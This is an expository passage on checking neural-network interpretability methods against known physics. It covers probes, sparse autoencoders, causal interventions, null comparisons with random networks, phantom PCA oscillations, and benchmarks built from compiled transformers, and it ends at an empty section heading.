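# Testing neural network interpretability methods against known physics

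## Why known physics can serve as a check on interpretability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. A trained network may predict very well without anyone knowing what its weights do, and interpretability research tries to find out. An interpretability method takes a trained network and describes which inputs matter to the output, which quantities the network represents internally, or how it gets from the input to the answer.

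Researchers can use known physics to check some of these descriptions. Physicists have exact equations for how two bodies orbit each other and a good approximate formula for how tightly protons and neutrons bind in a nucleus. A researcher can train a network on data about orbits or nuclei, interpret the network, and compare the interpretation with the theory. Researchers can't do this for most networks. For example, no one has an independent account of how a language model picks its next word, so researchers have to judge an interpretation of that process largely by how plausible it seems.

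The plausibility of an interpretation is weak evidence that it is correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The paper describes a similar test, which runs 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random so that it has learned nothing. A simple classifier that reads the numbers the model computes for each sentence still separates positive from negative reviews with nontrivial accuracy. The paper cites similar results for most families of interpretability methods, including those that intervene on the network.

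Adding more metrics does not obviously help. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, cite a review that counted over 400 metrics for judging explanations. They also cite several studies that found many widely used metrics unreliable, which they attribute largely to the lack of any external reference. Without a correct answer for comparison, a metric can only test whether an explanation meets criteria that the metric's designers thought sensible.

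### An early test, on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists had already faced this problem. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined neuroscientists applying their methods to a computer. One of them collects a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers, finds that those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card, and concludes that the video card is necessary for display. Her conclusion is correct, but she still understands little about how a computer works.

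Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran the experiment on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand at every level, from the flow of instructions down to single transistors. Using a simulation, they recorded all 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), then analyzed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

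Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, by forcing each one on, and checked whether the machine still drew the first frame of each game. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed and 186 that only one game needed. In a brain, cells like those 186 might have been mistaken for Donkey Kong cells or Space Invaders cells. That reading is plainly wrong for the chip, because its transistors implement simple functions such as adding and aren't specific to any game. Some transistors also switched at rates that tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five they display has a direct role in setting that brightness.

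Other results were correct but not very useful. When Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components, some components followed the chip's clock and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes instructions. Jonas and Kording's overall verdict depends on their judgement of what would count as a satisfying understanding, and they concede that starting up three games exercises only part of the chip. They still seem right to recommend trying a method on a system with a known answer before trusting it on one without.

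### Concepts and tools

Suppose a researcher trains a network to predict the period of a pendulum (the time of one full swing) from its length and the mass of its bob. The two numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is called its activation. Some networks take in discrete items, such as the proton number of a nucleus, and store a learned vector for each item, called its embedding.

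These vectors may have hundreds of entries, too many to inspect by eye. Principal component analysis finds and ranks the directions along which the vectors vary most, so a researcher can plot them along the first two or three and look for a pattern. A probe is a simple model, often linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations, such as the square root of the pendulum's length. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the quantity, but Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) point out in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that this does not mean that the network uses it. If the probe fails, it may only be because it was trained badly.

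A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a quantity in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers call it a feature when they claim that it stands for one identifiable property. In *PhysSAE* (2026), for example, an activation has 128 numbers and the dictionary has 512 entries. *Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (2026) trains its autoencoder on networks that represent quantum systems, without any physical labels, and only afterwards compares the features with physical observables. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) built synthetic data from known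 features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them, while accounting for around 71% of the variance.

Two other common tools are causal intervention and symbolic regression. In a causal intervention, a researcher changes a quantity inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. If a direction in the pendulum network's activations represents length, pushing the activations along it should lengthen the predicted period. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data or the network's outputs.

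### The test and its terms

The test itself has four steps.

1. Choose a domain with an established theory. For a pendulum with small swings the period is T = 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. Mass plays no part.
2. Train a network on data from that domain without giving it the theory. The pendulum network receives lengths, masses and periods, and never the formula.
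3. Apply an interpretability method to the trained network and record what it finds.
4. Compare the finding with the theory.

Physics-informed neural networks depart from the second step, because their training penalises any violation of a known differential equation. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) argues that such a network can still predict with low error and nearly satisfy the equation while its hidden layers bear little relation to the causal structure of the system. The last two steps are therefore necessary even when the theory is built into the training.

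Recent reviews of machine learning in physics give these two steps separate names. Gambhir and colleagues define interpretability as whether one can understand or approximate a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output, and explainability as whether one can map the interpreted model onto existing scientific knowledge. Astronomers' formulas for the density of dark matter halos are interpretable, because it is clear how each parameter shapes the curve, but not explainable, because no one knows why the curve has that shape. By these definitions, the comparison with theory tests explainability, though physicists often use the two words interchangeably.

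Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretation more broadly, as translating what a machine has learned into a language that humans understand. They also note that verifying whether a network has learned a concept one already has in mind is usually easy, while discovering a new concept without any initial idea is usually very hard. A test against known physics is verification, so a method could pass many such tests and still be of little help to someone who does not know what to look for.

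### Two unknowns

Even when the theory is known, the network may not have learned it. The test therefore has two unknowns: whether the network learned the theory and whether the method interpreted the network correctly. The answer to each can be yes or no, so there are four possible cases.

If the network learned the law and the method interpreted it correctly, the finding matches the theory for the right reason. If the network learned the law but the method misinterpreted it, the finding does not match the theory, and the method is at fault.

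A faultless method can also disagree with the known law if the network never learned that law. Suppose the longer pendulums in the training data always had heavier bobs. The network could then predict every period from the mass alone, and a method that reported this would describe the network correctly but contradict the textbook. *OpenXAI* (2022) gives an abstract example in which the labels depend on features A and B, but the model relies on C and D because they correlate with A and B. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) actually trained such a network, using images they designed so that objects at the centre and at the edge both mattered to the label. The network reached 100% accuracy by using the objects at the edge and ignoring those at the centre.

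In the last combination, the network did not learn the law and the method misreads the network. The finding then usually disagrees with the theory, but occasionally it matches, which is the dangerous case. Suppose all the pendulums measure between 1 and 1.2 metres. Over that range, the square root of the length departs from a straight line by about a tenth of one percent, so a linear probe can read the square root from any layer that merely passes the length along. A researcher who trains the probe will find √L inside the network, as the theory predicts, even if the network has only fitted a straight line.

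How strongly a match suggests that a network learned the law depends on how often such false matches occur. In an invented example, a researcher puts the probability that the network learned the law at 50% before interpreting it. The method reports the law for 80% of the networks that learned it (the detection rate) and for 30% of those that did not (the false-positive rate). Out of 100 such networks, 50 learned the law, and 40 of these give a match. Of the other 50, 15 also give a match. A match therefore raises the probability that the network learned the law to 40/55, or 73%. If the false-positive rate were 5%, there would be 2.5 false matches instead of 15, and a match would raise the probability to 40/42.5, or 94%.

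In general, with prior p, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the probability that a network learned the law after a match is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). The probability after a mismatch depends less on the false-positive rate. It falls to 22% with the higher rate and 17% with the lower one, and it doesn't fall further because the method misses one in five of the networks that learned the law.

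Few studies report a method's false positive rate or its detection rate. Researchers can estimate the false positive rate by running the method on networks that cannot have learned the law. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of comparison, with random weights as the simplest choice. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it requires networks that are known to contain the law.

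Neither unknown has a simple yes-or-no answer. In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) distinguish between a network predicting accurately, having learned the governing law, and using that law in its internal computation wherever the law holds. Their network receives the recorded motion of a person wearing 53 markers and predicts the radar signal that the person would produce. The relevant law is the Doppler relation f = 2v/λ, in which the frequency shift f is proportional to the speed v towards or away from the radar, and λ is the radar's wavelength. Neither f nor v appears in the training data. The researchers rescaled the speed by a range of factors and measured whether the predicted frequency scaled with it. They then copied the activations of selected components from the run with altered motion into the run with the original motion. Half of the network's components were enough to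 recover 91% of its agreement with the law. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the law than a successful probe would be. It identifies a set of components that produce the agreement, but leaves open much of how they compute it.

A network may have no single correct interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deepest problem in the field. Large networks contain redundant pathways, each able to produce the same behaviour on its own, and several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. An explanation that matches the known physics could be just one of these.

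### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is an independently established answer that an interpretation can be compared with. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about the model's behaviour. For tests against physics, the first kind is worth dividing further by whether the theory is exact.

The most direct kind of ground truth is knowledge of the network's own mechanism. This was available for the microprocessor, and Zhang and colleagues obtained it by setting their networks' weights by hand. Any mismatch between a method's explanation and the known mechanism is then an error in the method. The drawback is that the network is artificial. Zhang and colleagues note that one failure shows a method is not faithful for every network of that class, but a method that passes may still fail on another network. Miró-Nicolau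 and colleagues use trained networks instead. They remove one component of a synthetic input, record how much the output changes, and take that change as the component's true importance. This establishes which inputs matter but leaves the internal computation unknown. Nine widely used methods showed significant limitations when tested against these importance values.

A researcher who trains a network on simulated data, such as orbits computed from Newton's law of gravitation, knows the exact law that produced the data. But the network may have fitted the data in some other way, so the researcher still doesn't know what the network computes or whether an interpretability method describes it correctly.

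With measured data, a mismatch between an interpretation and known theory can also arise because the network has picked up something real that the theory leaves out. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), who study nuclear data in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, speak of a "plausible approximate 'ground truth'" because physicists' formulas describe nuclei well but miss some phenomena. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of a symbolic regression on gravitational data that returns V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³, Newton's potential plus an unexpected term. A physicist who knew only Newtonian gravity could not tell from the formula alone whether to blame the way the search scores simplicity, lose trust in the model, or conclude that Newtonian gravity is incomplete. General relativity does supply a correction of that form.

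### What physics offers

Other fields have established knowledge too, but physics is convenient because its textbook problems have few variables. Two numbers describe the pendulum's state, and two whole numbers identify a nucleus, so a researcher can often plot everything the network does. Many physical laws are also exact equations, so a researcher can measure how closely the network matches them.

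Physical laws also rule out certain dependencies. A pendulum's period must not depend on the mass of the bob, and in the Doppler case, motion across the line of sight must not shift the frequency. Symmetries and conserved quantities supply many such constraints, and each can help detect a wrong interpretation.

Simulated data is also easy to generate, which eases the problem of the two unknowns. Researchers can prevent a network from using mass as a stand-in for length by simulating pendulums whose masses and lengths vary independently. Simulation also makes interventions cleaner. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that removing a feature from natural data usually means replacing it with an estimate, which can create inputs unlike any in the training data. In a simulation, researchers can change the quantity and compute the new case.

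Some of these conveniences also create problems. The same physics often has several equivalent formulations, and a network might track energy and angular momentum where the researcher looks for positions and velocities. A naive comparison would then count a correct finding as a mismatch. False matches are a more serious worry. A researcher who knows the answer can keep trying layers, components and features until one resembles it, which is a form of confirmation bias. Gambhir and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what to do with each possible result. With 512 dictionary entries and a dozen known quantities, there are 6,144 correlations to check, and some will be high by chance.

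## How agreement with a known theory is measured

Researchers commonly measure agreement between an interpretation and a theory in four ways. They calculate how similar a component of the network is to a term in the theory, score a probe, carry out a causal intervention, or try to recover the law's formula. The same network can do very well on one measure and badly on another.

### Similarity to a theoretical term

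Suppose a network predicts the binding energy of nuclei. One of its components (a single unit, a principal component or a sparse autoencoder feature) takes the values c₁, …, cₙ on n nuclei, and a term in the theory takes the values t₁, …, tₙ on the same nuclei. Their cosine similarity is

cos(c, t) = Σcᵢtᵢ / (√Σcᵢ² · √Σtᵢ²).

The cosine similarity between a component's values and those of a term in the known theory equals 1 whenever the component is a positive multiple of the term. Correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean from its entries. The subtraction matters when all the values are positive. For example, if five nuclei have mass numbers A (the number of protons and neutrons) of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250, a component with the same positive value for every nucleus has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with A, even though it carries no information about A.

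Correlation avoids that mistake, but neither measure works well when terms resemble each other. The liquid-drop formula, the standard approximation for nuclear binding energy, contains a volume term proportional to A and a surface term proportional to A^(2/3). The table below compares them for the five nuclei. Its last row shows what remains of A^(2/3) after subtracting the best-fitting straight line in A.

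| A | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A^(2/3) | 13.57 | 21.54 | 28.23 | 34.20 | 39.69 |
| Residual | −0.90 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.74 |

The cosine similarity between A and A^(2/3) is about 0.993 and the correlation about 0.997, so a component that matches one term also matches the other. Using a wider range of nuclei barely helps to tell the terms apart, because the correlation would still be 0.992 if A ran evenly from zero upwards.

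Cosine similarity can be close to 1 even for a term that enters the component negatively. For example, a component equal to A − A^(2/3) has a cosine similarity of 0.989 with A^(2/3). Jointly fitting the component as aA + bA^(2/3) plus a constant gives the correct signs, with a = 1 and b = −1. But because the terms are so similar, noise makes each coefficient about 13 times as uncertain as it would be if the terms were uncorrelated.

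Residuals help for the same reason. Subtracting a straight line in A from the component leaves the arch in the table if the component is A^(2/3), and nothing if it is A. But the arch's typical size is under 3% of the range of A^(2/3), so a researcher needs either clean values or many nuclei to see it.

An intervention can separate the two terms more clearly. Suppose a researcher copies the component's value from a nucleus with A = 200 into a run on a nucleus with A = 50. The volume term raises the binding energy and the surface term lowers it, so the predicted energy should rise if the component supplies the volume term and fall if it supplies the surface term.

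Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare directions in activation space, such as two entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that cosine similarity ignores how the network uses those directions. They multiply it by how often the two features are active together and by how strong their activations are when that happens. Two directions can have a high cosine similarity but never interact, because no input activates both. Similarly, a high cosine similarity between a learned direction and a physically meaningful one doesn't show that the learned feature is active on the right inputs.

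### Reading a quantity out with a probe

The usual score for a probe is R². If yᵢ is the true value of the quantity for input i, ŷᵢ the probe's estimate and ȳ the average of the true values, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The probe must be scored on inputs it wasn't trained on, because a linear probe on an activation of 128 numbers can generally fit any labels on 100 inputs exactly, even random ones.

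Training and test sets need careful separation when inputs overlap. In the radar network that Chen and colleagues tested against the Doppler law, each input is a window of 256 frames of recorded motion, and a new window starts every 32 frames, so neighbouring windows share most of their frames. The researchers split the recording into continuous stretches and left a gap of eight windows between training and test data so that no frame appears in both.

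A layer that merely passes its input along can also give a high R² on held-out data, so comparing layers is more informative. The radar network receives positions, not speeds. Where the activations enter the part of the network that compares frames, a probe for each marker's speed reaches an R² of only 0.019. It reaches 0.76 on the combined output of seven attention heads, which are transformer components that decide which other positions in the sequence to draw information from. Six are the most relevant heads in the part that compares frames, and the seventh is from the part that compares markers. The network has evidently made speed much easier to read from its activations, which the 0.76 alone would not show.

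### Changing a quantity inside the network

Causal tests take three main forms. Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Rescaling multiplies a quantity by a known factor. Swapping, usually called activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

Ablation is the weakest of these tests of a law because it shows that a component matters but not what it does, as when transistors are removed from Jonas and Kording's microprocessor. Rescaling and swapping can test a quantitative prediction. If a direction in the pendulum network represents length, setting the activation along it to the value for a pendulum four times as long should double the predicted period. Checking only that the period gets longer would not rule out many wrong formulas.

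These tests can also mislead. An intervention may push the network's activations into a state they never normally enter, and the output then reflects how the network behaves in that state. Conversely, if two pathways both compute the length, removing one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the length.

### The Doppler law in a radar network

Chen and colleagues designed LAWFUL, which they presented at a workshop in July 2026, for laws that relate continuous quantities. They identify four gaps in earlier methods:

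1. Causal measures compare a narrow sample of discrete pairs of inputs, and none is designed to cover a continuous range of speeds or frequencies.
2. No published procedure tests whether the part of a network that implements a law works over the whole range where the law holds, rather than only on data like the training data.
3. No procedure verifies that this part respects what the law rules out, such as a frequency shift caused by sideways motion.
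4. Existing methods can find which connections matter, but they don't measure how a derived quantity such as speed passes through them.

The researchers claim to close the first two gaps and to lay the groundwork for closing the others.

Their measure of causal consistency starts from a recorded motion. They multiply every marker's speed towards or away from the radar by a factor α and leave the sideways motion alone. Under the Doppler law, every frequency should then also change by the factor α. The network predicts a whole spectrum, so they reduce each spectrum to one number, its average frequency weighted by power. For each α they fit a slope

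m(α) = Σz̄ᵢzᵢ(α) / Σz̄ᵢ²,

where z̄ᵢ is the average frequency for the original window i and zᵢ(α) is the one for the altered window. They calculate the same slope from the Doppler law, where it is close to α itself, and compare the two over all the factors:

M = 1 − Σ(m_network(α) − m_law(α))² / Σ(m_law(α) − m̄_law)².

Here m̄_law is the average slope under the law. The score has the same form as R², with a maximum of 1, and the trained network scores 0.988. A network that ignored the change in speed would have a slope of 1 at every α and score around −2.2 over the range the researchers use. They can compute the slopes only at a finite set of factors, so they interpolate the rest.

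The score tests proportionality, not the full law. Each slope compares the network's output with its own output on the original motion, so a network that predicted f = 3v/λ where the law gives f = 2v/λ would still score 1. Only the accuracy of the predictions can provide evidence for the factor of 2.

To locate the computation, Chen and colleagues divided the network into 18 components, which are attention heads and the small feed-forward networks that follow them. They built a circuit, meaning a subset of components that accounts for the behaviour, by repeatedly adding whichever component brought the score closest to the whole network's, then removing any that had become unnecessary. Three components recover about half the score, and a nine-component circuit recovers 91%. This circuit scores 0.90 when only its nine components receive activations from the altered motion. When only the other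 nine receive them, the score is −2.5, which is no better than ignoring the change. As a control, the researchers gave the circuit activations from a randomly chosen window with the same α, and the score fell to about −2.1. The nine components therefore need activations from the altered motion itself to produce the lawful response, and disturbing them is not enough.

The probes and the interventions give different results about which components matter. Among the heads that compare frames, the one with the highest R² for speed, at 0.21, reproduces less of the lawful response on its own than another whose R² is only 0.07. The nine components outside the circuit together give an R² of 0.35, though they contribute almost nothing to the response. A researcher who relied on probes would have picked out some of the wrong components.

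The test of the domain of validity measures where the agreement stops. The radar can resolve speeds up to 2.6 metres per second, and the fastest whole-body speed in the training data is 2.24, so Chen and colleagues set the limits at α = ±1.16. A negative α reverses the direction of motion. Within these limits the whole network follows the law closely. The circuit follows it most closely between 0 and 1 and starts to deviate earlier when α is negative, perhaps because components outside the circuit handle the reversal. Both deviate from the law as α moves past the limits towards ±2. The Doppler law holds at far higher speeds, so the limits are those of the instrument. The failure beyond them could come from the radar's limit, the lack of fast motion in the training data, or both.

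To check for effects that the law rules out, the researchers removed all motion towards or away from the radar and rescaled only the sideways motion. The network and the circuit both responded very little, as they should. For a stationary body, the network's response was zero, as the law requires, while the circuit's differed slightly from zero.

The researchers also looked at how the circuit responds to speed. An attention head has a pattern, which determines how much it draws from each frame, and values, which are the information it draws. Copying only the patterns from the altered run brought the score to about 0.64, while copying only the values left it at about −0.3. One head attends mostly to early frames and another to late ones, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the network estimates speed by comparing distances at different times. This explanation is plausible, but the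 evidence for it is less direct than the evidence for the circuit.

The demonstration tests only one linear law in one network of 3.2 million parameters. It changes speeds uniformly across the body and ignores the finer structure of the spectrum. Within those limits, it is a much more demanding test than a similarity score, because the law predicts the size of the response.

### Recovering the formula

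The most ambitious measure is whether a formula extracted from the network matches the known law in both form and constants. Gambhir and colleagues observe that Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or equals 1, but that only the measured value gives correct predictions.

For the pendulum, a researcher would check that the period varies as the square root of the length and that the coefficient is 2π/√g, or about 2.006 when the length is in metres and the period in seconds. Since the same law can take many algebraic forms, the researcher has to simplify the difference between the two formulas and check whether it is zero. This test is all-or-nothing, so a formula with one small extra term fails completely. Measuring numerical accuracy instead can be too lenient. A straight line that touches the true curve at 1.1 metres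 is nearly exact between 1 and 1.2 metres, but at 4 metres it gives 4.88 seconds where the law gives 4.01. Testing a candidate formula far outside the range of the data reveals this kind of error.

Even when a formula fitted to a network's outputs exactly matches the known theory, it describes only the function the network computes, and a very different internal computation could produce the same function. To learn about the mechanism, a researcher has to fit formulas to internal components and then check by intervention that the network uses them.

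### Null comparisons

A score of 0.9 means little unless it is compared with the score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. In the simplest null comparison, a researcher shuffles the labels so that the true speeds are paired with the wrong inputs, trains a new probe, and checks that R² on held-out data falls to about zero. If it doesn't, the data were split incorrectly.

Shuffling is too easy a test for similarity scores. It destroys the smooth dependence on A, so almost any component that varies smoothly with A will match the real term better than a shuffled one. A harder test compares the component with a decoy, a quantity that follows the same trend but is not part of the theory. For example, the logarithm of A is not in the liquid-drop formula, but its correlation with A is 0.973 for the five nuclei above. A component's match with a real term is only interesting if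 it is clearly stronger than its match with such decoys.

For probes, a suitable decoy is a nuisance variable that is irrelevant to the law but that the researcher has matched to the real quantity in range and variability. For a pendulum, this could be the mass of the bob. If a probe recovers the mass as well as it recovers the length, the layer may just be passing on its inputs. Probing an untrained network also helps check for this, since random weights can preserve much of the input.

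Researchers should also repeat training with different random seeds, so that each network starts from different weights. A match that appears in nine networks out of ten is much better evidence than one that appears in the single network a researcher chose to show. The error bars in the radar study come from ten seeds, but these vary only the random windows in the control, so they don't show whether a newly trained network would have a similar circuit.

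The threshold for a match has to be stricter when more comparisons are made. Comparing 512 features with 12 physical quantities gives 6,144 correlations, of which about 307 would pass the conventional 5% significance level by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.000008. With 100 independent inputs, this raises the correlation needed from about 0.20 to about 0.43. Searches for the closest direction have the same problem. In a space of 100 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the nearest of 3,200 other random directions, so a best match there should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero.

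### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made the untrained-network comparison for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on three random versions: the model before training, a model with every weight redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of the trained weights, and a model with its trained embeddings kept and all other weights redrawn. As a control, they also replaced the embedding of each token (a word or part of a word) with fresh random noise every time the token occurred.

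Most of the autoencoders were trained on 100 million tokens of text and had a dictionary 64 times as large as the activation, with 32 features active at once. The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model with 70 billion parameters read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in further examples were the ones that activated the feature. The score measures how well these judgements separate correct from incorrect markings, and a score of 0.5 is chance level.

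In the largest model, the random versions' scores overlapped with the trained version's, while the noise control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions did relatively worse. The autoencoder also often reconstructed activations from trained and random networks with similar accuracy.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Suppose an input x is a sparse combination of features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces WDz, which combines different directions using the same sparse z. An autoencoder could then recover z from a network that has learned nothing. They also found some evidence that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and leave open which effect matters more.

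Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, such as the word "trainers" in one untrained model. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. The average score does not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

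Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that found differences between trained and random networks. In one, description scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks, which fits Heap and colleagues' own results for small models. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way that most words are rare in text. Physical data could resemble either chess or text in this respect, so researchers studying a physics network have to compare it with a random one themselves.

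A follow-up by Korznikov and colleagues moved the randomness from the network to the autoencoder. They used trained language models, mainly one with 2 billion parameters, and tested three restrictions on what the autoencoder could learn. The first fixed its dictionary directions at random values. The second let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed at random values the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when individual features served as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used features to edit the model's output about a fact.

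The last pair of numbers is the most troubling, because editing is a causal test. A direction that can change the output as desired may not be one the network itself uses. However, some baselines are more random than others. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target orthogonal to that starting point, so this baseline leaves considerable room for learning.

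### Oscillations that come from the analysis

Principal component analysis can produce a physical-looking pattern from data that don't contain it. Shinn's 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations" showed that smooth data, or copies of a signal shifted in time, give components that look like waves even when nothing in the data oscillates. In a 2012 blog post, Konstantin made a list of random numbers, generated 1,000 copies shifted by random amounts, applied principal component analysis, and got sine and cosine waves. This happens because the correlation between two positions in shifted copies depends only on the distance between them, and sines and cosines are the natural components of any data with that property.

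Learned embeddings can show misleading patterns because neighbouring numbers often have similar vectors. In an invented example, the embedding of each proton number equals the previous one plus a random step in a high-dimensional space. These vectors contain no physics, but when their principal components are plotted against proton number, the first follows half a cosine wave, the second a full wave and the third one and a half. For a long sequence, component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variation, which is 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. Plotted against each other, the first two components trace a parabola, and all three form a smooth, twisting curve that a researcher could easily mistake for a discovery.

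Generalizing from Shinn's result, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in their commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that very different datasets can have the same principal components. Their examples are a plain cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur. More elaborate methods don't necessarily solve the problem. Dyer and Kording cite work showing that jPCA, a variant designed to reveal rotation in neural activity, finds rotation even where there is none.

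Kitouni and colleagues had to address this objection because the embeddings in their nuclear network form a helix. They note that phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies account for more of the variation. Their embeddings also separate even from odd proton numbers, which smoothness alone would not produce. When they set all but the first few principal components to zero, the network retained most of its accuracy.

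The accuracy test shows that the leading components carry information the network needs, but not that their wave-like shape matters. In the random-walk example, the first component still puts the proton numbers in order, which a network could use. Kitouni and colleagues tested the shape more directly by fitting a helix to the embeddings and changing its length and radius separately. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the downward curves in the predictions. These orderly effects are better evidence that the shape matters than its appearance on a plot.

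## Synthetic tasks where the correct explanation is known in advance

Researchers can know the law that generated a network's training data without knowing what the network itself computes. Some get closer to knowing this by planting a mechanism in the network, or by working out mathematically, before training, what a correct explanation must look like. Most of these tasks are not physics problems, but they are the strictest available tests of interpretability methods.

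### Networks with a planted mechanism

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One of the paper's programs reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

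The compiled network needs two working layers to compute the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The first writes a 1 wherever the letter is "x" and a 0 elsewhere. The second is an attention head that averages these values over all positions up to the current one. Both layers read from and add to the residual stream, a list of numbers that runs through the whole network. In this model, twelve of the list's 14 entries hold the input and the other two hold the program's variables, so a researcher knows what every entry means.

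Trained networks are much messier than compiled ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero and that no two features share a direction. Trained networks may store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks by relying on properties that trained networks lack.

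Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network for sorting numbers also worked almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, even though the training explicitly rewarded matching the original layer by layer. The original program was therefore no longer an exact description of the compressed network. The original network has a separate entry for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seems to store the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method.

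Gupta and colleagues instead train new networks to contain a chosen circuit. They replace a component's activations with those from another input, make the same swap in a compiled reference network, and penalise the new network if the two outputs differ. This ensures that the chosen components play their intended roles, but components outside the circuit could still affect the output, so the researchers also swap activations in those components and penalise any change in the output. When they left out this second penalty, outside components often affected the answer.

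The collection has 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the connections between components, and its score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it.

One of the two best methods was ACDC, which works backwards from the output, removing connections one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output enough. It clearly beat subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which learns which components it can mask out. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied on circuits researchers found by hand, did not show which of the two was better. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients (the output's rate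 of change with respect to internal quantities), did poorly. A variant that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC.

These rankings may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Such small gradients would handicap gradient-based methods, but might not occur in ordinary networks. ACDC, by contrast, relies on interventions, as the training does. The researchers describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on these small networks will also fail on large language models. That claim seems too strong if the unusual gradients cause some of the failures.

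Whether a planted circuit counts as the true circuit depends on the type of intervention used to test it. When Gupta and colleagues swapped activations or replaced them with their averages, components outside the circuit had almost no effect. But in one network, half of the outside components changed at least 75% of the outputs when their activations were set to zero. This may be because a component can supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which swapping preserves but zeroing removes. The researchers accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many in the field consider zeroing unreliable.

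### Contributions that can be calculated

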